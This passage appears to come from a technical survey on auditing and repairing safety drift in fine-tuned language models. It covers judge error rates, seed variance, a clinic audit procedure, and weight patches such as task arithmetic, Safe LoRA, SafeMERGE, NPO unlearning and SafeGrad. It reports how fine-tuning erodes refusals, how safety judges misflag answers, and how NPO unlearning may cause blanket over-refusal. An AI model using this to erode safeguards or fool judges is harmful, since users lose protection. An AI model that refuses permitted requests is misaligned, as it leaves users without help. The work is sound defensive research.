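| Chinese | +4.4 | +7.5 | −3.1 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.7 | −2.8 |
| Swahili | +0.3 | +2.5 | −2.2 |

Taken literally, the last column would mean that fine-tuning made the model safer in three languages, even though it refused fewer harmful requests in each.

The subtraction can be wrong in either direction. A model that refuses less will answer more of the alarming-sounding prompts, which gives the judge more text to flag. Some of those answers may really be unsafe, in which case the subtraction removes too much, but nobody has read them. The judge may also flag odd answers more often when the question is harmful, in which case the subtraction removes too little. In addition, language models translated the Korean prompts, and nobody checked the translations.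 The 7.2 points are best treated as a rough estimate of how much might be left, not as a strict lower limit.

The control gave a clearer result in one experiment. After the team fine-tuned Tiny Aya on news summaries, flags rose by 4.5 points on harmful Korean prompts but didn't change on harmless ones. This makes it less plausible that the rise came from a change in how the model's style affected the judge's flags, although nobody read those answers either.

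A developer also needs to know whether fine-tuning damaged the model generally. Tiny Aya's score on ordinary instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a 7-point scale after fine-tuning. The random weight changes from the opening section barely changed the Korean flagged rate, but they didn't lower the instruction score either, so general damage could still explain the fine-tune's effect on the flagged rate.

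To test for damage, the team added only a quarter of the fine-tune's weight change to the original model. The Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable loss on ordinary instructions. After subtracting the change on harmless prompts, the rise was 3.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The two controls therefore conflict here, because using less of the weight change avoids detectable damage but makes the effect too small to separate from judge error.

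### Correcting the score with human labels

A developer with enough human labels can estimate α and β and solve the earlier equation for p:

p = (flagged rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. The developer must estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. In the invented example above, 15% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful and the judge flagged 18.8%. With the error rates for that model (8% wrong flags and 20% missed harmful answers), the formula gives (0.188 − 0.08)/0.72, or 15%. With the reference model's rate of wrong flags (2%) instead, it gives 21.5%. The corrected drift would then be 16.5 points, further from the true 10 than the uncorrected 12.9.

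Fiedler saw this happen with the biology questions. Using one set of error rates for both models moved the first judge's estimate further in the wrong direction, from 12.7 points to 33.0. Using separate error rates avoided this confidently wrong estimate, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because the judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

Small samples of labels also leave wide uncertainty. Crayton corrected one comparison with 48 labelled answers for each type of prompt and got a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. It is usually better to have people mark both models' answers to the same prompts and compare the marks directly.

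### How unreliable judges are on difficult answers

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from four models, and most of the prompts came from automated attacks, though some were plain requests. People agreed with the judge in only 22% of cases. The labelling rule was not especially lenient, since it counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

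The team then tested four other judges on a set that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's, another sign that a judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it is scoring.

Safety judges may still be useful in an ordinary audit despite these numbers, because the first judge's filter had removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. However, an audit's conclusion often depends on the answers that are hard to classify. When the easy answers get the same verdict before and after fine-tuning, all of the measured drift comes from the hard ones. A judge that is right 95% of the time overall could still be wrong on many of the answers whose verdicts changed.

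Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because two judges that agree may just share a weakness. For some types of request, the four judges were almost unanimous and wrong. The accuracy of at least three judges fell from over 50% to 30% or less on answers that all the others had misjudged.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of the answers it flags as harmful that people confirm. In one of their comparisons, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful after this correction. The correction doesn't count harmful answers that the judge missed, so it would understate the drift in the invented example (8 points instead of 10). Like the error rates, precision has to be measured for each model.

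### Variation between runs

Even with a perfect judge, results would vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. They used five random seeds for each setting and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 150 checkpoints. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the choice of seed.

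The size of the rise depends on the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 prompts out of 440. A developer who used the first seed without a repair and the second with one might conclude that the repair had made the model worse.

Scores also varied when the team retested the same checkpoint with random sampling, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for insults about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user on one run and wrote xenophobic remarks on another, so a single test could have produced either answer.

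The team also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions to test whether the training process itself weakens safety. The drift was much smaller than with the datasets' original answers, and one epoch on the Dolly questions improved safety. New content in the training data therefore seems to contribute more to the drift than LoRA or compressed weights do.

Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the answers were when a model fulfilled a request for hate speech. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, while Llama's changed little even though it fulfilled more requests. Two models with similar compliance rates can therefore differ in how toxic their answers are.

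### A procedure for checking a result

A developer should choose one version of the judge and one set of instructions before starting, and keep both unchanged. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that the same judge flagged more answers when its instructions described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they used equivalent descriptions. The clinic described earlier, which fine-tuned a model on its consultations, could then check an apparent loss of safety in Portuguese as follows.

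1. Check that the answers are coherent. Measure their length and perplexity, count repeated sentences, and generate again any that reached the token limit. Report incoherent answers separately instead of counting them as safe or unsafe.
2. Run the same judge on both models' answers to harmless Portuguese prompts. If flags rise there too, the judge may be reacting to style, and someone should read the newly flagged answers.
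3. Run a second judge, preferably one that measures something different, such as refusal instead of harm. Test both against human labels for answers from each model. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in wrong flags takes about 292 harmless answers on each side when those rates are around 20% to 30%, so thirty labels can reveal only a serious problem.
4. Give native speakers a shuffled set of answers from both models, without the model names or the judge's verdicts. Include every prompt on which the verdict changed and a random sample of the rest, then weight the counts as in the reader 2 calculation. At least two people should read the same answers, after agreeing on what counts as unsafe. Reader 2 marked 640 answers in at most 101 minutes, so this is affordable, though less than ten seconds per answer is probably too fast for medical advice.
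5. Repeat the measurement. If the clinic only wants to know whether to release one checkpoint, it should test that checkpoint several times with the sampling settings that patients will get. If it wants to know whether its training data causes drift, or whether one repair beats another, it needs several seeds. Three seeds are few: going by the spread between seeds alone, the Korean rise of 12.7 points has a margin of about 5.2.
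6. Use a paired test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts on the same documents, warns that an unpaired test would be invalid for such data. It uses the exact form of McNemar's test because few results changed in some comparisons.

The clinic will probably test three languages, which gives it three chances of a false alarm. With independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%. The Holm correction, which *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* also uses, reduces this risk. The clinic would compare its smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Lost in Refusal* did not correct for its many checks, so its borderline results deserve some caution.

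A non-significant result doesn't by itself show that the model is as safe as before. The clinic should decide in advance how large a loss of safety would matter, for example 5 points, and check whether the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size. If it doesn't, the clinic needs more prompts or more readers before it can treat the model as unchanged.

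## Repairing the finished weights

A developer who has confirmed a loss of safety may be able to repair the checkpoint without repeating the fine-tune. Weight patching changes the weights by arithmetic, while unlearning trains the model further. Both methods have to undo the fine-tune's unwanted changes while keeping the wanted ones, which are mixed into the same weights.

### Adding a safety vector

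Task arithmetic is the simplest patch. Treat all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers, θ. The safety vector is the difference between two such lists:

τ = θ_aligned − θ_base

In SafeTune, θ_base is the reference model and θ_aligned is the same model after extra DPO on human preferences. Everything the two models share cancels out, which leaves only what the preference training changed. The developer then adds a multiple of that change to the drifted checkpoint:

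θ_patched = θ_drifted + ατ

The drifted checkpoint is the reference model, θ_base, plus the change from fine-tuning, F, so adding ατ gives θ_base + F + ατ. The addition doesn't alter F, but each layer uses the summed weights, so τ can interfere with what the model learned from fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has only two weights, one that mostly affects refusal and one that mostly affects the task. The reference model's weights are (1.0, 1.0). Extra safety training moves them to (2.0, 0.5), so the difference is τ = (1.0, −0.5). Fine-tuning the reference model instead moves its weights to (0.4, 1.6), which makes it better at the task but less likely to refuse.

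| Strength α | Refusal weight | Task weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no patch) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

At α = 0.6, the refusal weight returns to its starting value, but half of the task gain is lost. At full strength, the refusal weight ends up 0.4 past its starting value and only a sixth of the gain remains. No value of α restores refusal and keeps the whole gain, because τ doesn't point exactly opposite to the drift. Overshooting can also damage a real model as well as make it more cautious, because its layers depend on one another and a large enough push in any direction can leave it unable to write sensibly.

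The sample code in SafeTune's paper is a poor guide to choosing the strength, α. A sample settings file uses 1.0 and a sample class for new patches uses 0.7, but Seth and colleagues settled on 0.2 for their clinical assistant.

In their wider trials, task arithmetic raised the mean refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 13.6% to 68.0% after the model had trained on code, still 10 points below the reference model. On Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths, which had barely drifted, it raised the rate from 77.5% to 96.7%, compared with 80.3% for the reference model. The vector comes from extra safety training, so it can make a model refuse more than its reference did. Nobody can tell whether those 16 extra points are an improvement without an over-refusal rate for the patched model.

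*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning* (2024) describes an even cheaper alternative, which combines the fine-tuned model with the original aligned one, so the developer needs no safety vector. As a weighted average, this is

(1 − λ)θ_drifted + λθ_base = θ_base + (1 − λ)F

which is just the reference model with a smaller dose of the fine-tune. That can go a surprisingly long way. When the *Lost in Refusal* team kept only a quarter of its fine-tune's weight change, the rise in the Korean flagged rate fell from 12.7 points to 4.0. A patch that requires two extra models should at least beat this.

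### Which model to subtract

SafeTune's Python example subtracts the instruction-tuned Llama, while its command-line example and settings file specify the pretrained one. Here P is the pretrained weights, I is the change from Meta's instruction and safety training, F is the change from fine-tuning, and S is the change from the extra DPO. The drifted checkpoint is P + I + F.

| Base | Safety vector | Patched model |
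|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | S | P + I + F + αS |
| Pretrained | I + S | P + (1 + α)I + F + αS |

With the pretrained base, the patch adds all of Meta's post-training a second time, at strength α. Most of this "safety" vector would probably be ordinary instruction-following, since I covers all of Meta's post-training and S covers only one additional round of preference training. At α = 1.0, the value in the settings file, the model would contain I twice at full strength.

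The paper's text supports the Python version. It calls the starting point of the fine-tune an "aligned instruct base" and uses the same symbol for it in the formula for τ. The command-line example also drops "Instruct" from the names of the drifted and aligned models, which is another sign that its model names are shorthand.

But the pretrained model is the right one to subtract in other methods, such as Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE. Their papers describe using the difference between a chat model and its pretrained version to judge or filter the fine-tune's change. Neither method adds that difference to the model, so it can't be applied twice. A developer should check the repository's notes for the method before choosing a base. Another quick check is to compare the size of τ with the size of the fine-tune's own weight change, because a τ many times larger than expected probably came from the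 wrong pair of models.

### Projecting the update with Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the fine-tune's change instead of adding to it. They assume that the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model marks out the directions in which weights can move safely, and that fine-tuning damages safety when it moves the weights in other directions. The method treats each matrix that LoRA changed separately:

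1. Subtract the unaligned matrix from the aligned one to get V.
2. Compute a matrix C from V that keeps the part of an update lying along V's directions. The exact formula is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The fast one, which Hsu and colleagues recommend, is VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the update ΔW and its filtered version CΔW. A value of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.
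4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

The method needs only the two reference models, without data or training. Meta publishes both for Llama. Hsu and colleagues also tried replacing the pretrained model with an unaligned one, which they made by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples, and got almost the same results.

The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the original model scored 1.06. The task score is word overlap with human summaries in the first two rows and the score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general conversation, in the others.

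| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.27 → 1.06 | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 → 1.30 | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 → 1.09 | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| 100 harmful examples only | 4.66 → 1.06 | 4.54 → 6.34 |

For the summaries, the method replaced only seven matrices, about 11% of the total, at a threshold of 0.35. Llama-3-8B needed about 35% of its matrices replaced, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to its weaker original alignment.

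Replacing every matrix, as in the last row, gives a model almost indistinguishable from the original, which had an MT-Bench score of 6.31. This may be because the fast formula shrinks the update as well as selecting directions. For example, if V has 0.3 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then ‖V‖ = 0.5. The fast formula multiplies the first direction by 0.09/0.5 and the second by 0.16/0.5, which turns an update of (1, 1) into (0.18, 0.32) and makes it 74% smaller. The cosine similarity is still 0.96, because it ignores size. The exact formula would return (1, 1) unchanged, as it does for any square V that has an inverse.

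The differences between real chat and pretrained models also consist of small numbers, so replacing a matrix may nearly delete the fine-tune's change to it. Deleting a harmful update would restore safety whether or not V has anything to do with safety. The first two rows are better evidence for the method because the model kept its new skill, but resetting the same seven matrices to their original values would be a useful control.

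Other users have needed very different settings. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95. Its Safe LoRA runs did poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, so it switched to Zephyr-7B. It warns that a weak aligned model makes the projection ineffective. *CSULoRA* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing choice by keeping the part of the update that lies fully inside the estimated safety directions and weakening the rest by degrees.

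In an outside test, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA generally made Llama models safer but worse at their task. On science questions with written reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B's flagged rate fell from 10.8% to 6.0%, and its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. On school maths, Qwen3-4B's flagged rate fell from 8.5% to 6.9%, while its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.1%. Developers can't assume that Safe LoRA will be at least as safe as plain LoRA, because the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions had a higher flagged rate (10.0% against 7.8%).

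### SafeMERGE's layer-by-layer test

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's test but change what happens to a layer that fails it. They first train a second LoRA on the original model, using only harmful prompts with safe answers. When the similarity for a layer falls below the threshold, SafeMERGE blends the two updates:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

With α = 0.7, for example, a layer that fails keeps 70% of its task update and gets 30% of the safety update. Layers that pass keep their task update unchanged. A higher threshold makes more layers fail, which generally improves safety but lowers task performance. The best thresholds were between 0.6 and 0.8, and the method typically changed about 30 LoRA layers.

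The method needs the drifted checkpoint, a pretrained model, its chat version and the safety LoRA. Between 100 and 2,500 public safety examples were enough to train the LoRA, and a developer can reuse it for later fine-tunes of the same model.

Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with Safe LoRA and two whole-model repairs. RESTA subtracts the weights of an unsafe model, and its variant RESTA-Instruct merges the fine-tuned model with the original. The comparison used PubMedQA, which tests models on biomedical questions, and harmful prompts from the DirectHarm benchmark. Llama Guard judged the answers to the harmful prompts.

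| Version | Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | Flagged | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 5.0% | 58.4% | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 72.6% | 12.5% | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| RESTA | 57.1% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 18.8% |
| RESTA-Instruct | 64.5% | 8.1% | 69.3% | 17.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 71.4% | 10.7% | 74.4% | 22.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.2% | 8.1% | 72.9% | 8.2% |

RESTA made Llama-2 nearly as safe as the original but removed almost everything the model had learned about biomedicine. RESTA-Instruct and SafeMERGE reached the same flagged rate on Llama-2, but SafeMERGE was nearly 8 points more accurate. This is good evidence for changing only some layers.

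When Djuhera and colleagues instead picked the layers whose weights had changed most, Llama-3.1-8B's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 78.5% using the similarity test. This is weak evidence that the similarity test finds the right layers, because the layers that changed most are likely to be the ones that learned the most maths. A random choice of layers would be a fairer comparison.

SafeMERGE also uses new safety data to train its safety LoRA, which Safe LoRA doesn't do. This probably explains why Qwen-2 ended with a lower flagged rate than before any fine-tuning. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, so some of that drop could come from needless refusals.

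SafeTune's version takes only the drifted, base and aligned models, with no separate safety LoRA, so it seems to use the change from the extra DPO both as the test for each layer and as the material for the blend. It also computes that change from a different pair of models than the original method does, so the published range of 0.6 to 0.8 may not apply.

### The clinical assistant

SafeTune's medical case study tests these patches on a realistic checkpoint. After fine-tuning on 8,000 consultations, the assistant began answering questions such as how to make illegal drugs. Seth and colleagues tuned three patches separately and reported the best setting for each. MedMCQA is the medical exam.

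| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Drifted | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

SafeMERGE did best overall. In 4.3 seconds it recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals and nearly three quarters of the lost AdvBench ones, without lowering the exam score. RESTA left the AdvBench result worse than it was before the repair.

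The difference between SafeMERGE and task arithmetic is less certain. Every refusal rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 prompts per benchmark, and a rate of 92.0% is impossible on AdvBench's full set of 520. If each benchmark used 200 prompts and the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 5.5-point lead on AdvBench has a margin of error of about 6 points. The two methods tied on HarmBench.

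The repair also improved the answers to some, but not all, of the 18 test questions. The repaired model clearly refused a request to forge a prescription, which the drifted model had deflected. It also refused the question about taking controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet, which the drifted model had answered with a repeated stock sentence. A clinic that stopped here would release a model that still failed to refuse 28% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 13% before the fine-tune.

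In a separate run, Seth and colleagues applied task arithmetic at full strength. Refusals fell to 13.5%, far below the drifted model's rate, and the exam score fell to 20.7%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The safety patch most likely reduced refusals by breaking the model. Seth and colleagues don't name the benchmark behind the 13.5%, but AdvBench's phrase matcher would give gibberish a similarly low refusal score. HarmBench's classifier might have rated the same broken model as safe.

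### Unlearning by negative preference optimisation

For unlearning, the developer supplies two sets of examples. In a safety repair, the forget set pairs harmful prompts with the answers the model should stop giving, and the retain set contains ordinary tasks the model should still do well.

The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the forget set's answers less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get smaller. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model trained this way soon lost its general usefulness and then produced gibberish. Its forgetting also improved only briefly before getting worse.

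Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It takes the DPO formula and drops the preferred answer, leaving only the rejected one. For each forget example, let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability when unlearning began. The loss is the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

over the forget set. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

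2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the value in SafeTune's example, the multiplier falls to 0.67 once an answer is a thousand times less probable than at the start, 0.18 at ten billion times and 0.02 at 10²⁰ times. These ratios are so large because they cover whole answers. In a 100-token answer, a 10²⁰-fold drop makes each token on average only 37% less probable. The smaller β is, the further an answer's probability must fall before the multiplier shrinks noticeably, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

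Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO can still cause collapse, so developers usually add the ordinary training loss on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities.

However, the NPO term doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. As harmful answers become less probable, other text must become more probable, and in a model with earlier safety training, that text is most likely a refusal. The developer wants refusals for harmful prompts, but if the retain set contains only routine medical questions, nothing in the loss stops the model from also refusing a worried parent's question about paracetamol. In the extreme case, the model refuses everything. Zhang and colleagues point out a similar failure in their own field, where a model that always replied "I don't know" would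 score well on forgetting but be useless.

SafeTune's NPO scores are high enough to raise this suspicion. On Llama-3.2-3B after training on code, NPO raised the mean refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, compared with 78.1% for the reference model. For the mean over seven benchmarks to be that high, the rate on each must be at least 93.7%. The model must therefore open at least 93.7% of its AdvBench answers with a stock refusal, which rules out gibberish as the explanation but not blanket refusal. Seth and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for this model, and their complete capability results cover only Llama-3.1-8B on maths and law. NPO may have repaired the model very well or made it refuse harmless requests too.

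A developer can prevent some over-refusal by including questions that sound alarming but are harmless, with good answers, in the retain set. These should be different from the questions in the over-refusal test, or the test will be too easy. Unlearning may also suppress an answer without erasing it, and in other work, light fine-tuning has brought unlearned behaviour back.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

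Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE both rely on the claim that safety training moves the weights within a small subspace (the set of all combinations of some chosen directions), while useful fine-tuning mostly moves them elsewhere. If this is true, a developer could repair safety without undoing the useful fine-tuning.

Some results support this. *LoX* strengthens an aligned model before fine-tuning by pushing its weights further along the main directions of its safety training. This lowered the rate at which later attacks and harmless fine-tuning broke the model's safeguards by 11 to 54 percentage points. However, *LoX* attributes the effect to the model moving to a flatter region, where any change to the weights matters less. That explanation could hold even if the directions were not specific to safety.

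Ponkshe and colleagues tested the claim on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. They took the difference between each aligned model and its pretrained version, as Safe LoRA does, and ranked its directions by size. They repeated this with a model they trained only on safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change along the top-ranked directions.

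The subspace contained the same share of the harmful changes as of the useful ones, about what a random subspace would contain. But the part inside the subspace had an unusually strong effect. Compared with an equally large part in random directions, it made the models better at maths when the change came from training on maths, and more harmful when it came from training on harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are the directions in which a model is most sensitive to training of any kind, rather than directions specific to safety.

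The team also tried to repair a model fine-tuned on 80% maths and 20% harmful data by removing the part of the fine-tune along the top directions. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and harmed maths ability less.

This appears to conflict with Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that Ponkshe and colleagues found most potent. The explanation may be that Safe LoRA's fast formula can make the kept part much smaller, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used a true projection, which leaves it at full size. If so, Safe LoRA works largely by undoing the fine-tune in selected layers.

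The experiments are limited because the unsafe changes came from training on harmful answers, not from accidental drift, and the team looked only for linear subspaces. How the developer trains for safety might also matter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how much a safety update overlaps with the main directions of the model's existing weights, where zero means no overlap. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for safety training with LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. A safety LoRA like SafeMERGE's may therefore interfere less with general ability than the difference between two fully trained models. The measurement doesn't show that a safety LoRA would avoid overlapping with a medical fine-tune, which changes the weights in its own directions.

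In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning leaves a model's safety structure largely intact. They computed the loss (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) for each item in several datasets before and after fine-tuning. The losses before and after had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 on harmful content, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on medicine, code and general questions.

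A high correlation isn't enough to show that the model is still safe. It measures whether the same items stay relatively improbable, and a shift that affects them all equally doesn't change it. If fine-tuning made every harmful text ten times more probable, the correlation would be 1 even though the model would be much less safe. In the team's own example, the average loss on harmful content fell from 8.54 to 8.09, which means the content became more probable on average. The dataset, HEx-PHI, consists of harmful instructions. If the losses were computed on the instructions and not on answers to them, they are little evidence of whether the model would refuse.

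Their repair method could work even if this argument fails. It needs a forget set and a retain set, like NPO, and tries to solve

maximise L_forget(θ), subject to L_retain(θ) ≤ L_retain(θ_drifted) + 0.1

The repair makes harmful text as improbable as possible while letting the loss on useful text, called the retain loss, rise only slightly. To calculate the change to the weights, Bach and colleagues take the gradient of the forget loss, which is measured on harmful text, and multiply it by the inverse of the retain loss's curvature. The curvature describes how sharply the retain loss bends in each direction. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the retain loss curves 100 times as sharply in the first direction as in the second. The change is then proportional to (0.01, 1), so the repair moves the first weight, which matters more to the useful task, only 1% as far as the second.

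Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the method approximates the curvature and works only with the LoRA weights. The approximation also replaces the strict limit on the retain loss with small steps, so a developer still has to measure how much the repair damages performance. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on Dolly and report that the method reduced harmful answers while maintaining or improving task performance.

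This doesn't necessarily contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who tested whether a fixed set of directions, taken from earlier safety training, is specific to safety. The curvature method uses examples of the work the developer wants to protect to search each drifted model for a direction in which the weights can move with little harm to that work. Such a direction can exist even if no region of the weights is used only for safety, but the developer needs the right examples to find it.

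For patching, the case against a separate safety subspace currently looks stronger than the case for one. Task arithmetic can work without such a subspace, since the vector only has to increase refusal on balance. But if the vector also changes the directions that matter most for the model's other abilities, side effects should grow quickly with its strength, which is consistent with the clinical assistant's collapse. A developer should try several strengths, starting low, and score the model on its real task at each. The weighted average of the fine-tuned and reference models should be included as a control, because it only scales down the fine-tune's changes. If the safety vector does no better than this average, it isn't contributing much safety of its own.

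A patch also can't restore safety behavior that its safety vector doesn't contain. In SafeTune's finance case, weight patching raised the credit-risk model's general refusal rate from 87.5% to 93.5%, slightly above its level before fine-tuning. Refusals of requests that broke fair-lending rules rose only from 0% to 4.2%, which would be one more refusal if the test had 24 prompts.

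## Repeating the fine-tune with safety constraints

A developer who still has the training data and controls the training run can fine-tune the reference model again, this time adding a loss term or extra data to protect refusals. SafeTune's intervention guide recommends trying constrained fine-tuning first for anyone with this much access. Customers of hosted fine-tuning services usually can't change the training method, but they can add example refusals to the training data.

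The main drawback is the second training run. In *Lost in Refusal*, a plain fine-tune of Tiny Aya on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on a laptop, and the same run with SafeGrad took 88. The developer also has to repeat the whole audit, including the task tests, because the result is a new model rather than an edited version of the old one.

### Gradient surgery

SafeGrad uses the ordinary task loss and a safety loss, which measures how far the model has moved on a small set of harmful prompts. Simply minimising the task loss plus ρ times the safety loss, where ρ sets the weight given to safety, can fail when the task loss affects the model's updates more strongly than the safety term does.

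A training step moves the weights by −ηd, where η is the learning rate and d is the chosen direction. If the step is small, the safety loss changes by about −η(d·s), where s is the gradient of the safety loss. A step with d = t, where t is the gradient of the task loss, therefore raises the safety loss whenever t·s is negative.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, remove the part of t that causes the rise. They subtract a multiple of s, chosen so that what remains is at right angles to s. Setting (t − cs)·s = 0 gives c = t·s/‖s‖², so

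t′ = t − (t·s/‖s‖²)s if t·s < 0, and t′ = t otherwise

d = t′ + ρs

For a model with two weights, suppose t = (4, −6), s = (1, 2) and ρ = 1. Then t·s = 4 − 12 = −8 and ‖s‖² = 5, so c = −1.6 and t′ = (4, −6) + 1.6 × (1, 2) = (5.6, −2.8). Adding s gives (6.6, −0.8). In the table, progress is the dot product of the step with each gradient. Multiplying it by the learning rate gives the approximate fall in the corresponding loss.

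| Direction of the step | d | Task progress | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (4, −6) | 52 | −8 |
| Plain sum, t + s | (5, −4) | 44 | −3 |
| SafeGrad | (6.6, −0.8) | 31.2 | 5 |

Simply adding the safety gradient to the task gradient still makes the model less safe. SafeGrad improves safety as much as training on the safety examples alone would, but loses 40% of the task progress.

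The protection is less exact in a real run. The safety gradient comes from a small batch (four refusals per step in *Lost in Refusal*), so it only roughly represents safety in general. Yi and colleagues also train with the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step separately for each weight and can restore part of the component that the surgery removed.

The safety loss is a KL divergence between the reference model's token probabilities and the current model's. Ordinary training on a refusal rewards only the exact tokens in that refusal, while the KL loss also penalises shifts in probability among all the other tokens the model could have produced. With LoRA, computing this loss doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because switching off the added matrices restores the reference model.

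Gradient surgery may have little effect when the training data is harmless. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. It was 0.02 for purely harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. However, *NeuronGuard* (2026), which uses a different safety loss, reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Its version of the surgery randomly chooses which of the two gradients to correct, so that the same goal isn't compromised every time.

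The two findings are compatible, because the average could be near zero even if almost half the steps conflict. The KL loss also tends to create conflict as training goes on. It is zero at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. Afterwards it pulls the model back toward the reference, so any task step that continues the drift works against the KL loss.

SafeGrad adds ρs, the scaled gradient of the KL loss, even in steps without a conflict. Its benefit on harmless data could therefore come mostly from the KL loss rather than the projection. A run with the KL loss and without the projection would settle this, but neither SafeTune's trials nor *Lost in Refusal* includes one.

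### Vaccine and Lisa

Vaccine trains a model to tolerate shifts in its internal activations. At each step it finds the small shift that would raise the loss most, applies it, and then updates the weights to keep the loss low anyway. *Vaccine* (2024) introduced the method for safety training, where the loss is measured on safe answers, so the model learns to refuse even when its activations are disturbed. *Antibody* (2026), another defence, notes that methods at this stage require extra work only once, before any fine-tuning, but can't adapt their protection to the data that comes later.

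SafeTune's sample code runs Vaccine on the user's own data. With medical data, this would train the model to answer medical questions under perturbation, using a loss that has no term for refusal.

Lisa alternates blocks of task and safety training. The blocks would otherwise partly undo each other, so Lisa adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of the previous block. The penalty applies equally in all directions, so it slows useful learning as well as harmful drift. Unlike SafeGrad, Lisa doesn't check whether a particular task step opposes safety.

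### Mixing refusals into the training data

The simplest alternative needs no new training code. The developer adds harmful prompts, each answered with a refusal, to the training file and fine-tunes as usual. The reference model can write the refusals. *Lost in Refusal* gave the original Tiny Aya 72 harmful prompts kept out of the tests, and used the 47 answers that the judge labelled both safe and a refusal (18 in English, 16 in Chinese and 13 in Korean).

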